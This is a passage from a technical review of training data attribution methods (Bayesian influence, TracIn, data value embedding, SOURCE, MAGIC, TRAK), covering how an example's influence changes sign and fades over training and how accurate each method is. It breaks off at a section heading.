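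The decomposition is exact, but it only shows that influence can change sign. Whether it actually changes sign depends on the covariances and losses, which the theory doesn't provide. The theory also describes a Bayesian learner that receives more and more data, whereas an optimiser follows a single path and may stay in one phase even after a different phase has become more probable. Lee and colleagues call this the main theoretical gap in their work. In practice, a sampler that stays close to one checkpoint may also never visit the other phase, and its estimate would then omit the between-phase part.

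### A network that learns animals and plants

The clearest evidence comes from a network small enough to retrain and to analyse with formulas. Lee and colleagues took the task from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), a study of how networks learn categories. The network must give the features of each of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The objects form a tree in which animals divide from plants, mammals from birds, and dogs from cats. The network is linear with two layers of weights, so its output is the input multiplied by two matrices.

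The network learns the broadest distinctions first. Each distinction corresponds to a pattern in the data with a strength $s$. The network's version of that pattern reaches half its final size after about $\frac{\tau}{2s}\log(s/g_0)$, where $g_0$ is its tiny initial size and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The difference between animals and plants affects all eight objects, so it has a larger $s$ than the difference between dogs and cats.

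A gradient dot product shows why the dog's effect on other objects changes sign. Each object has its own input unit. For two different objects, the dot product of their loss gradients in this network is

$$\nabla L_i\cdot\nabla L_q=(h_i\cdot h_q)(r_i\cdot r_q),$$

where $h$ is the activity of the hidden units and $r$ is the error, meaning the correct features minus the predicted ones. As in TracIn, a positive value means that a small training step on one object lowers the loss on the other.

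Suppose the network has learned to separate animals from plants but not mammals from birds. It predicts the same features for every animal, as if each were half mammal and half bird. Training on the dog raises "mammal" and lowers "bird". Because the sparrow's hidden activity is still the same as the dog's, its prediction moves the same way, which is wrong for a sparrow.

With one feature per category, there are $1+2+4+8=15$ features, as in Lee and colleagues' dataset. If the network learns each level of the tree completely before starting the next, the dot products are as follows.

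| Learned so far | Dog and pine | Dog and sparrow | Dog and cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features common to all objects | −0.42 | +0.06 | +0.54 |
| Animals versus plants | 0 | −0.61 | +0.20 |
| Mammals versus birds | 0 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Dogs versus cats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dog helps the sparrow while the network is learning what animals have in common, and harms it while the network is learning to tell mammals from birds. Its effect on the cat changes sign one level later. With only one layer of weights, different objects would share no weights, so the dot product between them would always be zero. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* also finds that categories separate step by step in deep linear networks but not in shallow ones.

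Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with three measures. They estimated Bayesian influence at checkpoints throughout training. They also derived a formula for how the network at each moment would respond to a small change in one object's weight. Finally, they measured one object's cumulative effect throughout training by retraining without it. By all three measures, the dog's influence on the sparrow was helpful at first and harmful later. The harmful effects were largest when the network's hidden activity for the two objects began to separate. A regularised version of the ordinary influence function gave similar results.

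The Bayesian estimate's agreement with retraining is not fully independent evidence, because Lee and colleagues tried many sampler settings and displayed the estimate that correlated best with retraining. The correlation changed smoothly with the settings, so the displayed result wasn't an isolated lucky choice. The retraining curve and the formula don't depend on the sampler, and together they establish the sign change for this network. But removing one of eight objects is a much larger change than removing one image from thousands, and few real datasets have such a regular hierarchy.

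To isolate particular times, Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for only 100 epochs, starting a new experiment every 200 epochs. Removing it around epoch 3,000 raised the cat's loss the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 lowered that loss the most. The dog's influence on the cat therefore changed from helpful to harmful, which matches the Bayesian estimate. The sparrow's critical period came earlier than the cat's, as expected from the order in which the network learns the categories.

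### Sign changes between groups of tokens

Lee and colleagues measured Bayesian influence between tokens (words and word fragments) in Pythia-14M, the smallest of a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used 600 short text sequences and divided each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, which gives a correlation with the same sign. They averaged the correlations for each pair of token classes, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and word endings.

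One class contained *induction* tokens, which complete a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. For example, if "Harry Potter" appears twice in a text, the second "Potter" is an induction token. The helpful influence among these tokens began to grow around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier research had found that the internal mechanism for induction in Pythia models forms and weakens on a similar schedule. This is good evidence that influence changes in size as a model acquires an ability, but it isn't evidence of a sign change.

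Very early in training, opening brackets and similar delimiters helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. The influence soon changed sign, and each class increasingly harmed predictions of the other as the model learned to distinguish them. The reason is probably the same as for the dog and the sparrow: what the two classes share is useful at first, and their differences matter later.

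An average over classes can change sign even if no individual pair does. Suppose one pair of tokens has a correlation of +0.3 and another −0.2, so the average is +0.05. If the first falls to +0.1, the average becomes −0.05. Lee and colleagues also found differences within the two classes when they separated the brackets by type. As training continued, opening and closing brackets came to help each other for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses. The class averages therefore combine helpful and harmful relationships, and they can't show how many individual training examples reversed their effect.

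The public checkpoints are far apart in the period when induction develops, so Lee and colleagues trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. They tested it on random token sequences whose second half repeated the first, so the model could predict the second half only by copying. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply and then levelled off. The model's *induction heads*, the components that do the copying, began to form just before the rise. Influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low, which rules out a change that affected all tokens equally.

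### Extra weight at different times

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues intervened in training instead of only measuring it. They trained a language model with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window. The window started at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000, and they compared each result with a run that had no extra weight. All runs had the same starting parameters and data order.

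The effect of the extra weight depended on when it was applied. In the earliest windows, it delayed the formation of induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. In the window from step 2,000 to 2,500, it barely changed how quickly they formed. In later windows, it sped up their formation, and when the window started at step 4,000 or 5,000, the induction score rose rapidly during the window. The direction of these effects matched the Bayesian influence among induction tokens in the unmodified run, which became more helpful slowly at first and much faster after about step 2,000.

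This experiment is the strongest causal evidence in the paper that the same kind of data can help at one time and harm at another. Unlike the brief removals of the dog, it followed the model long after the change in weight, so it captured lasting delays. But it tested only how the model acquired one ability, and it measured the combined effect of all induction tokens, so the sign for an individual example could differ. Every run also started from the same parameters, so we don't know how much the critical times would shift with another seed.

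### How much the estimated signs depend on the sampler

Repeating the small network's retraining tests on full-size training runs would take far too much computation, so evidence about signs has to come largely from estimates, which may be unreliable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports an LDS of only 0.110 for its estimates in a fine-tuning task on Pythia-14M, the model Lee and colleagues studied, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient dot products. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. On CIFAR-10, however, Bayesian influence performed about as well as EK-FAC and better than TRAK computed from a single checkpoint.

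In the same paper, Bayesian influence and EK-FAC sometimes gave opposite signs at the same checkpoint. For a query image of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to Bayesian influence and harmful according to EK-FAC. One proposed explanation is that the two methods operate at different levels of detail. Oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. If so, the sign depends partly on how far the sampler moves from the checkpoint, and a change in its settings could be mistaken for a change during training.

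The sampler is not guaranteed to give correct results on a neural network. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain that existing convergence proofs assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, which even deep linear networks violate. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks, where the true learning coefficient $\lambda$ is known. The version Lee and colleagues used, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, performed best. This supports using it on the animals-and-plants network, which is also a deep linear network, but is weaker evidence for using it on language models.

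For Pythia, Lee and colleagues tried only a few settings and report that the overall pattern over time didn't vary substantially among them. They chose which results to show by how well influence identified other tokens of the same class. That is reasonable, but it doesn't test influence against retraining. The sign change between delimiters therefore has weaker support than the one between the dog and the sparrow.

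Two other studies measure changing influence without this sampler. In *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used simulated training steps to estimate how training on one example changes the loss on others, and found distinct phases that evolve during training. Xu and Wu sorted the examples in their one-epoch removal experiment by how their effects changed over training. Depending on the model and dataset, between 65% and 98% had a stable influence, and the rest mattered mainly early or mainly late, or had a fluctuating influence. The grouping used standardised effects, so it doesn't show how many examples had an influence that changed sign. But it suggests that large changes over time may be limited to a minority of examples.

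### Changes over full language-model pretraining

The evidence from larger models measures something else. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, from August 2026, scores an update by how much closer it brings the parameters to their final values $\theta^*$:

$$\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

If the final value of a single parameter is 5, a step from 1 to 3 reduces the squared distance to that value from 16 to 4 and scores +12. A step from 6 to 7 increases the squared distance from 1 to 4 and scores −3. The calculation uses no query, so a negative score doesn't mean that an update raised the loss on anything.

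The study estimated each training example's share of this movement in 18 Pythia training runs, for models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution was largest around step 40,000 of 143,000. For most of the first 70,000 steps, at most about 1% of examples had negative contributions, but 8–10% did near the end. Science and computing texts were common among the lowest contributors in the first half of training. Later they became less common among the lowest contributors and more common among the highest, while the opposite happened for literature. Models with 410 million parameters or more showed similar changes among the lowest contributors, but the results for the highest contributors varied more with model size.

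These patterns do not show individual examples changing sign, because the study drew a new sample of training data for each interval and so compared different texts at different times. The share of negative scores may also grow because an ordinary noisy update is more likely to point away from the parameters' final values as the parameters get closer to them.

Using an early endpoint can reverse much of the ranking. When the endpoint was the parameters at step 30,000, the ranking of examples had an average Spearman correlation of −0.55 with the original. An example that moves the model towards its state at step 30,000 may therefore move it away from its final state.

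The study also calculated gradient dot products between training examples and held-out texts from four subject areas, to compare this with influence on a query. Training texts from the same area as the held-out texts were strongly overrepresented among the top scores early in training, and less so later. The shift from literature to science and computing did not appear consistently. So the data that seem important at each stage depend on whether one measures movement towards the final parameters, the loss on a particular kind of text or, as in Wang and colleagues' data value embedding, the effect on the final model.

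## How later training preserves or erases an early contribution

A TracIn score counts each drop in the query's loss at the step where it happens. But the parameter shift that caused the drop carries into later steps, where some updates shrink it to almost nothing and others leave it nearly intact. *Unrolled differentiation* follows the shift through all the later steps, so it estimates the training example's effect on the final model.

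### Following a shift to the end of training

Take two runs that are identical except that the second skips example $z$ at step $s$. Just after that step their parameters differ by

$$d_{s+1}=\eta_s\,\nabla L(z;\theta_s),$$

divided by the batch size if the batch gradient is an average. From then on both runs train on the same batches. Their gradients still differ, because their parameters do. To first order, the difference in gradients is the batch's Hessian $H_t$ times the difference in parameters, so each step changes the displacement to

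$$d_{t+1}\approx d_t-\eta_tH_t\,d_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,d_t.$$

Each later step multiplies the displacement by its own factor of $I-\eta_tH_t$. The dot product of the final displacement with the query's gradient in the final model gives the earlier formula for the timed removal effect.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, introduced this formula to data attribution.

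With one parameter and curvature $h$, each later step multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta h$. If the curvature is zero, the displacement does not change. If $\eta h=0.5$, each step halves it. Negative curvature enlarges it, and if $\eta h$ is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots and the displacement changes sign.

In a model with many parameters, how much of an early contribution survives depends on its direction in parameter space. Suppose an early example shifts the parameters by 1 in each of two directions, and each later step multiplies the first shift by 0.5 and the second by 0.99. After ten steps, about 0.001 of the first shift and 0.90 of the second remain. The example then has almost no effect on a query whose final gradient points in the first direction, but most of its original shift still affects a query whose final gradient points in the second.

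The example with step contributions of 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.4 had a TracIn score of 0. Suppose the model has one parameter, the query's gradient is constant, the last four training steps use the example, and each step halves the displacements from earlier steps.

| Use | Step contribution | Later steps | Share that survives | Effect on the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 3 | 1/8 | +0.05 |
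| 2 | +0.3 | 2 | 1/4 | +0.075 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 1 | 1/2 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Total | 0 | | | −0.425 |

The example is harmful overall because its harmful contributions came last, when little training remained to undo them. The total would be +0.425 if the order were reversed, whereas TracIn gives 0 for both orders.

With zero curvature, every share in the table would be 1 and the unrolled total would be 0, the same as TracIn's. HYDRA, a 2021 method, makes this simplification by setting every later Hessian to zero. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* that approximating the Hessian accurately matters for good attribution.

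### Cancellation that is real

The unrolled score is also a sum over steps. When training uses an example several times, Hara and colleagues add up the effects of those uses, as in the last column of the table. Ilyas and Engstrom also write the exact influence function as a sum, with one term per training step, each measured on the final model.

Positive and negative terms can cancel here too, but this cancellation accurately reflects the model. A total of zero can still mislead someone who could drop the example from only one epoch. If the example's surviving effects are +0.3 from one epoch and −0.3 from another, dropping it from either epoch alone would change the query's loss by about 0.3.

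The formula assumes that the later batches stay fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this assumption fails if the model's behaviour determines what data it sees next, as when a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The formula is also only a first-order estimate of what removal would do. For neural networks, Hara and colleagues could prove only a loose error bound, which grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the run. Their proof assumes that the curvature falls during training. It also assumes that the learning rates shrink so fast that their sum stays bounded however long training lasts, which is true of few real schedules.

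### Four ways to carry out the calculation

Hara and colleagues work backwards from the query, because following each example's displacement forward would take a separate pass per example. They start with the query's gradient at the end of training and multiply it by $I-\eta_tH_t$ for each step, from last to first. In the four-use example, this turns a query gradient of 1 into 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. At each step, dot products with the training gradients give the scores of all the examples in that batch. One backward pass covers every training example for one query, but it needs the parameters from every step. Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

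Three later methods make the calculation practical for larger models. Wang and colleagues' *data value embedding* approximates the curvature, Bae and colleagues' SOURCE approximates the course of training, and Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC approximates neither but takes more computation per query.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data value embedding | Each example's gradient at the step that used it, and the learning rates | A vector for each use of each example, which gives a timed removal effect for any query | Storage for all the vectors, then one dot product per score | Training is plain gradient descent, and products of training gradients approximate the curvature |
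| SOURCE | A few checkpoints and the learning rates | One score per example and query, averaged over possible batch orders | With $C$ checkpoints, $C$ times an ordinary influence function | Gradients and curvature stay roughly constant within a segment of training |
| MAGIC | A training run that can be repeated exactly | The exact response of one query's output to every example's weight | Three to five times the cost of training, per query | The output responds smoothly to small changes in the weights |

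### Data value embedding

In the formula for the timed removal effect, only the query's gradient in the final model depends on the query. Wang and colleagues compute everything else in advance, as one vector for each use of each example. This vector is the displacement that the use left at the end of training. Its dot product with a query's gradient gives the score, so users can choose their queries after training.

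The method approximates the Hessian of a batch by adding up the products $gg^\top$ of its examples' gradients. That makes a backward recursion possible. With $M$ starting at zero for the last step, the vector for an example used at step $t$ is

$$v=\eta_t\,(I-M)\,g,$$

and after each step the algorithm adds $vg^\top$ to $M$ for every example in the batch.

Suppose a one-parameter model takes its last three training steps at a learning rate of 0.1, each on a single example. The gradients are 2, 1 and 2, and the first and third examples are copies of the same text.

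1. For the third step, $M=0$, so $v=0.1\times2=0.2$. Then $M$ becomes $0.2\times2=0.4$.
2. For the second step, $v=0.1\times(1-0.4)\times1=0.06$, and $M$ becomes $0.46$.
3. For the first step, $v=0.1\times(1-0.46)\times2=0.108$.

The two copies have the same gradient, but the earlier one leaves a displacement about half as large. An influence function computed from the final model gives both copies the same score.

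In the recursion, $M$ grows with each later example and reduces an earlier example's vector most when their gradients are similar. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, an early text about quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow, because the model would have learned the same thing from them. If few such texts follow, the early one keeps more of its influence. This loss of influence differs from forgetting, since the model may retain the material but no longer depend on the first text that taught it.

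On Pythia-410M, computing and storing these vectors was about 16 times faster than the equivalent step for LoGRA, an influence-function method that also compresses gradients. It was faster because the gradients are recorded during training, whereas LoGRA must recompute them all on the final model. Both methods needed about 170 gigabytes of storage for 1% of the Pile.

The product of loss gradients is a crude approximation of curvature. In a logistic regression, the exact curvature along an example's margin gradient is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, but the approximation gives $(1-p)^2$. The two agree at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.99$ the approximation is 99 times too small, and at $p=0.1$ it is 9 times too large. The method may therefore understate how much confidently predicted examples erase and overstate how much poorly predicted ones do. The approximation also never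 gives negative curvature, so with small learning rates it can represent a displacement that fades or persists, but not one that grows.

### Three periods of influence in pretraining

Wang and colleagues used the method to study when data matters most to a language model. They trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile and averaged each batch's estimated effects on the final model's loss on held-out text. Influence was very high briefly at the start, stayed much lower through a long stretch of early and middle training, and then rose gradually towards the end.

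Wang and colleagues explain the rise in influence late in training by erasure, since later examples have fewer steps after them. The early peak in influence needs another explanation, because the earliest examples have the most steps after them. Gradients are large at the start and shrink quickly, so the first examples change the model a lot and later ones erase relatively little of that change. Part of this follows from the approximation, which treats small later gradients as small later curvature. When they estimated influence on intermediate checkpoints, the earliest examples lost much of their influence as training went on, but still ended with more than those from the middle.

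The curve shows influence per unit of learning rate, because Wang and colleagues divided each batch's scores by the learning rate at that step. The rate climbed from near zero during the first 2,000 steps and declined later. A batch trained at a twentieth of the peak rate needs twenty times the plotted influence to have the same actual effect on the model as a batch trained at the peak. The early and late periods therefore stand out less in their actual effects than in the plot.

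GPT-2 showed the same three periods when trained from scratch, both on 1% of the Pile and on WikiText-103. But when Wang and colleagues continued training an already pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, the late rise did not appear. It did appear when they continued training on WikiText-103 for three epochs, and they attributed this to overfitting on a small dataset. The late rise therefore depends on the data and the starting point.

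One query from the GPT-2 run on WikiText-103 illustrates how later training can erase an early contribution. The query was an exact copy of a training text about a military video game, so one would expect that text to score highest. It did for the models saved after the second and third epochs, but for the model saved after the first epoch, a text about the history of a war scored higher. According to Wang and colleagues, this happened because training had used the video game text during the low-influence period, and later steps had weakened its effect.

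One experiment tested whether the timing of data selection matters in practice. While training Pythia-410M, the researchers drew twice as many candidate examples as they needed for each batch and kept the half whose gradients best matched those of held-out text. Selecting examples this way only in the early period, under 4% of training, gave about half the improvement of selecting throughout. Selecting during the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout.

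This supports the idea that early and late choices matter more. The check is fairly independent, since the selection rule didn't use data value embeddings. All the strategies eventually used the whole dataset, so the test varied the order of the data, not which examples the model saw. The reported savings are also hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues say that selecting early and late cut the extra computation more than fivefold. With those step numbers, that is possible only if the run had fewer than 22,500 steps, which would make 2,000 steps about 9% of it. Either the early-only test stopped sooner or one of the figures is wrong.

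A larger doubt is that the recursion assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Wang and colleagues trained these models with AdamW. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients and uses a running average of their squares to scale each parameter's step, so an example continues to affect updates after its own step through both averages. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the recursion that follows the parameters and both averages together. For GPT-2 trained further on WikiText-2 at a learning rate of 0.00005, this version's correlation with true timed removal effects was 0.83, compared with 0.43 for the plain version. The three periods come from the plain version, so their exact shape is uncertain.

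### SOURCE: training in segments

SOURCE, a method by Bae and colleagues, removes the need to record every training step. It divides training into a few segments and estimates each segment's average gradient and curvature from the checkpoints inside it. Their experiments used up to six checkpoints and two or three segments.

Within a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, every step then has the same effect on a displacement. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the share of an earlier displacement that survives the whole segment is

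$$(1-\bar\eta\sigma)^K\approx e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}.$$

An example also creates new displacements within the segment, and later steps in the same segment partly erase them. Adding up what survives gives a geometric series, and its sum is proportional to the example's average gradient times

$$\frac{1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

With 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, $\bar\eta K=10$. In a direction with curvature 1, practically nothing from before the segment survives, and the second expression is close to 1. In a direction with curvature 0.01, about 90% survives, and the second expression is 9.5. The ordinary influence function would use $1/\sigma$, which is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second. It assumes that training has converged in every direction, but in the flat direction it has gone only about a tenth of the way.

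This also connects unrolling with the methods that use only the final model. With one segment, the second expression behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\gamma)$ with $\gamma=1/(\bar\eta K)$, which is an influence function with a regularisation constant. A constant of this kind improved TRAK's scores at large projection sizes. In Bae and colleagues' derivation, the constant reflects how much training took place, so it should be larger when training is shorter or the learning rate is lower.

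The number of segments decides how much cancellation happens before the method accounts for erasure. If the four-use example is all one segment, its average step contribution is 0 and so is its score. Two segments of two uses have averages of +0.35 and −0.35. Within each segment, the surviving shares of the two uses are 1/2 and 1, so the totals at the end of the segments are +0.525 and −0.525. The second segment's two steps reduce the first total to a quarter, or 0.131, and the final score is −0.394. That is close to the exact −0.425. (The figures use exact powers of one half instead of the exponential.)

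A sign change within a segment is therefore mostly lost, but one between segments remains visible in the separate segment terms until they are summed. It helps to place a segment boundary at any point in training where a reversal is expected.

SOURCE is naturally suited to training in explicit stages, such as on one dataset and then another. It computes the displacement from the first stage and passes it through the second, which shows how much of the first dataset's influence is left. A method that uses only the final model can't separate the two stages. SOURCE still can't distinguish two copies of an example within one segment, because it averages over the steps at which each could have appeared. Like data value embedding, it uses an approximation without negative curvature, so it can't represent displacements that grow.

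### MAGIC: exact differentiation through one run

With the seed fixed, the final output depends only on the weights of the training examples. To differentiate it with respect to all of them, Ilyas and Engstrom use an algorithm called REPLAY, which works backwards through the run:

1. Start with the gradient of the query's output in the final model.
2. Load the model, the optimiser's running averages and the batch from the step before.
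3. Compute how much a slight change in each example's weight at that step would change the final output, and add this to the example's total.
4. Convert the gradient into one for the earlier state and repeat from step 2.

For plain gradient descent, REPLAY performs the same calculation as Hara and colleagues' backward pass. It also handles Adam without a separate derivation, because it differentiates whatever update rule the training used. REPLAY stores only some of the training states and recomputes the others. The number stored grows with the logarithm of the run's length, so a run of 2,000 steps needs about a dozen. Ilyas and Engstrom applied it to fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, though the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters.

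Attributing one CIFAR-10 prediction took about 15 minutes on one GPU, much less than a full TRAK ensemble takes. Attributing a thousand predictions would take a thousand times as long, while TRAK's total time would hardly change.

Only the derivative is exact, so the predicted effect of deleting data can still be wrong. The derivative is useful only if training is *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and finding a smooth version can take some work.

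A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The rest of the run is then smooth enough for MAGIC, but MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data in those first steps. If Wang and colleagues are right about the early peak, that data has more influence per unit of learning rate than any other data in the run.

### Many queries from fewer replays

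In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published a way to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for many queries. Their *sketched metadifferentiation* relies on the linearity of differentiation, so if REPLAY starts with the sum of two queries' gradients, it returns the sum of their influence scores. One replay can measure any weighted combination of queries this way.

It is difficult to recover each query's scores from their sum. Suppose the influence scores of two training examples, A and B, are (2, 0) for the first query and (2, 2) for the second. A replay with the summed gradients returns (4, 2). The best estimate of a query's scores that is a multiple of (4, 2) is the projection of those scores onto (4, 2), but computing it requires the dot product of (4, 2) with the scores themselves, which are unknown.

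A second pass computes these dot products. It runs forwards through training, changes all the example weights at once in proportion to the measurement, and records how the final parameters respond. The dot product of that response with each query's gradient is 8 for the first query and 12 for the second. Dividing by the measurement's squared length, 20, gives 0.4 and 0.6, so the estimates are (1.6, 0.8) and (2.4, 1.2). B gets a score of 0.8 for the first query, although it has no influence on that query. A second replay with a different combination would recover both queries exactly.

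How queries are combined matters because they can cancel too. If two queries have opposite gradients, their sum is zero and the replay returns zero. Chen and colleagues' first method, MAGE, chooses weights from the leading eigenvectors of the table of dot products between query gradients. Two opposite queries get weights of opposite sign, so their measurements reinforce each other.

MAGE is designed to reconstruct the whole table of influence scores with the smallest total squared error, which favours queries with large scores. On CIFAR-10, the size of a query's scores varied by more than eight orders of magnitude, and a quarter of the queries accounted for 99% of the squared total. With 500 replays for 1,000 queries, MAGE's overall relative error was 0.0045, but the average error per query was 0.45. The second method, SPELL, estimates the size of each query's scores from the measurements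 so far and rescales the queries so that each counts about equally.

With 50 replays for 500 queries on CIFAR-10, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for MAGE and 0.91 for 500 exact replays. Each of the 50 replays also needs a forward pass, so SPELL reduces computation by somewhat less than tenfold relative to exact replay, and its LDS is less than half as high. Separate replays are still the better choice for a handful of important queries.

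The forward pass comes from *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026). All the methods above assume that the effects of removing several examples add up, but Gunn also computes higher-order derivatives, which capture interactions such as those between near-copies. The method does this by following random combinations of weight changes forward through training. The queries can be chosen later, because the stored results describe the final parameters rather than a particular output. In theory, enough computation and storage can make the prediction error as small as desired, if the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough. The evidence that they do comes from a few experiments on microgpt, a minimal language model.

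## How accurate attribution is at different points in training

TRAK can compute scores from a model taken at any point in training, and it needs no record of the training run. To see how much the point matters, Park and colleagues trained 100 separate CIFAR-10 models, stopped them all after the same number of epochs, and computed TRAK scores from them with $k=1{,}000$. They then used the LDS to compare the scores' predictions with the outputs of models retrained in full.

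| Epochs before stopping | LDS | Share of the 25-epoch LDS | Total training, in 25-epoch runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% | 40 |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% | 60 |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% | 100 |

Gradients from later in training predict the effects of retraining better, but most of the gain comes in the first ten epochs, and even one epoch gives somewhat informative scores. This fits the idea that a network's features change quickly at first and then settle. But the residual terms change too, and Park and colleagues didn't report whether the kernel terms or the residual terms improved. Combining kernel terms from one epoch with residual terms from another would show which.

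Stopping training early is a poor way to save computation. A hundred one-epoch runs took as much training as four full runs and gave an LDS of 0.100. The last 20 checkpoints from each of five full runs, also 100 in total, gave 0.329. The second test used a larger projection, but that explains little of the difference, since 100 fully trained models gave 0.355 with the larger projection and 0.308 with the smaller one.

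Some of the information in early scores doesn't come from training. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* computed scores from networks with random starting parameters, using 5,000 training examples and 500 queries. TRAK's scores were informative even then, and they improved as the ensemble grew. An untrained classifier gives every label roughly the same probability, so the residual terms are nearly equal and differences between scores come almost entirely from the kernel term. That term probably measures how similarly an untrained network of that type responds to two examples. A positive LDS after one epoch is therefore weak evidence that the scores reflect anything the model learned in that epoch.

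### Two readings of a low early score

The early scores may be bad estimates, or they may be good estimates of the early model, which differs from the final one. In the network that learns animals and plants, the dog helps the sparrow at first and harms it later. A method that correctly found the early help would score lower on the LDS, because the LDS uses only fully trained models.

Measuring the output of each retrained model twice would separate these readings.

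| Source of the scores | LDS for outputs after 1 epoch | LDS for outputs after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Models stopped after 1 epoch | Not reported | 0.100 |
| Models stopped after 25 epochs | Not reported | 0.308 |

If the missing figure in the first row were high, the early scores would be accurate for the early model. Measuring it requires no extra training, only saving the outputs of each retrained model after its first epoch. Each column would need its own correction for retraining noise, because models may disagree more at one epoch than at another.

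### TRAK, TracIn and SOURCE on the same test

In the original 2023 comparison on CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.271 with 20 models, while TracIn reached only 0.056 with the same number. Linear datamodels, fitted directly to the outputs of 5,000 trained models, reached 0.199.

A year later, Bae and colleagues got different results with a small network trained on about 6,000 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset. They removed half the data, as Park and colleagues had, and computed each method's scores from one training run and from ten. The last column below shows their figures extended to an unlimited number of runs, using the formula for noise in attribution scores.

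| Method | What it uses from each run | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs | Projected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | Every step, no curvature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | Six checkpoints, no curvature | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | Final model, projected gradients | 0.08 | 0.26 | Unclear |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | Final model, detailed curvature | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints, detailed curvature | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

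TracIn beats TRAK easily with one run, but TRAK is ahead with ten. From one run to ten, TRAK's LDS rose by a factor of about 3.2, the most that averaging ten equally noisy sets of scores can achieve ($\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$), so its scores from a single run were almost entirely noise. Poor tuning may partly explain this, since this version of TRAK used 4,096 projection dimensions for about 6,000 examples, with no regularisation.

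Averaging TracIn scores over several runs hardly improves them, so the same errors must recur in every run. Using more checkpoints probably wouldn't help either, since HYDRA uses the parameters from every step and still does worse than an influence function that uses only the final model. Both HYDRA and TracIn leave out curvature, which determines how much of an early contribution remains after later training.

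SOURCE had the highest single-run LDS on every task in the paper's main comparison, which included regression, image classification and text classification. With ten runs, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

Since a high LDS is weak evidence that a score's sign is right, Bae and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They took 100 test examples that the model classified correctly, removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful, and retrained. Removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples caused more misclassifications than removing those of the other methods. This tests whether the top-ranked examples are actually helpful, but doesn't test the rest of each ranking.

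### Unfinished and multi-stage training

SOURCE had a larger advantage on tasks where the final model poorly reflects how training went. In two of these tasks, Bae and colleagues randomised 30% of the labels or target values and stopped training after three epochs. In two others, they trained the model in stages. In one of these, a network learned handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then digits rotated by 30 degrees. The queries came from the second stage, and each method had to predict the effect of removing data from the first.

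TRAK and ordinary influence functions can't separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues pooled the two datasets for those two methods. On these four tasks, SOURCE computed from a single run usually beat the other methods' ten-run ensembles.

The two-stage result is convincing because the other methods lack information needed to answer the question. The three-epoch result is harder to interpret because those tasks combined short training with bad labels. A cleaner test would keep the data the same and vary only the stopping point, for both the attributed models and the retrained ones. It would also supply some of the figures missing from TRAK's test by epoch.

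Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, also proceeds in rounds. *RL-IF* (2026) tested attribution on two consecutive rounds of training for simulated walking robots. Its method, which tracks the influence of data beyond the round in which it appeared, predicted the effects of removing data substantially better than TracIn did.

### Exact influence and the fixed-seed test

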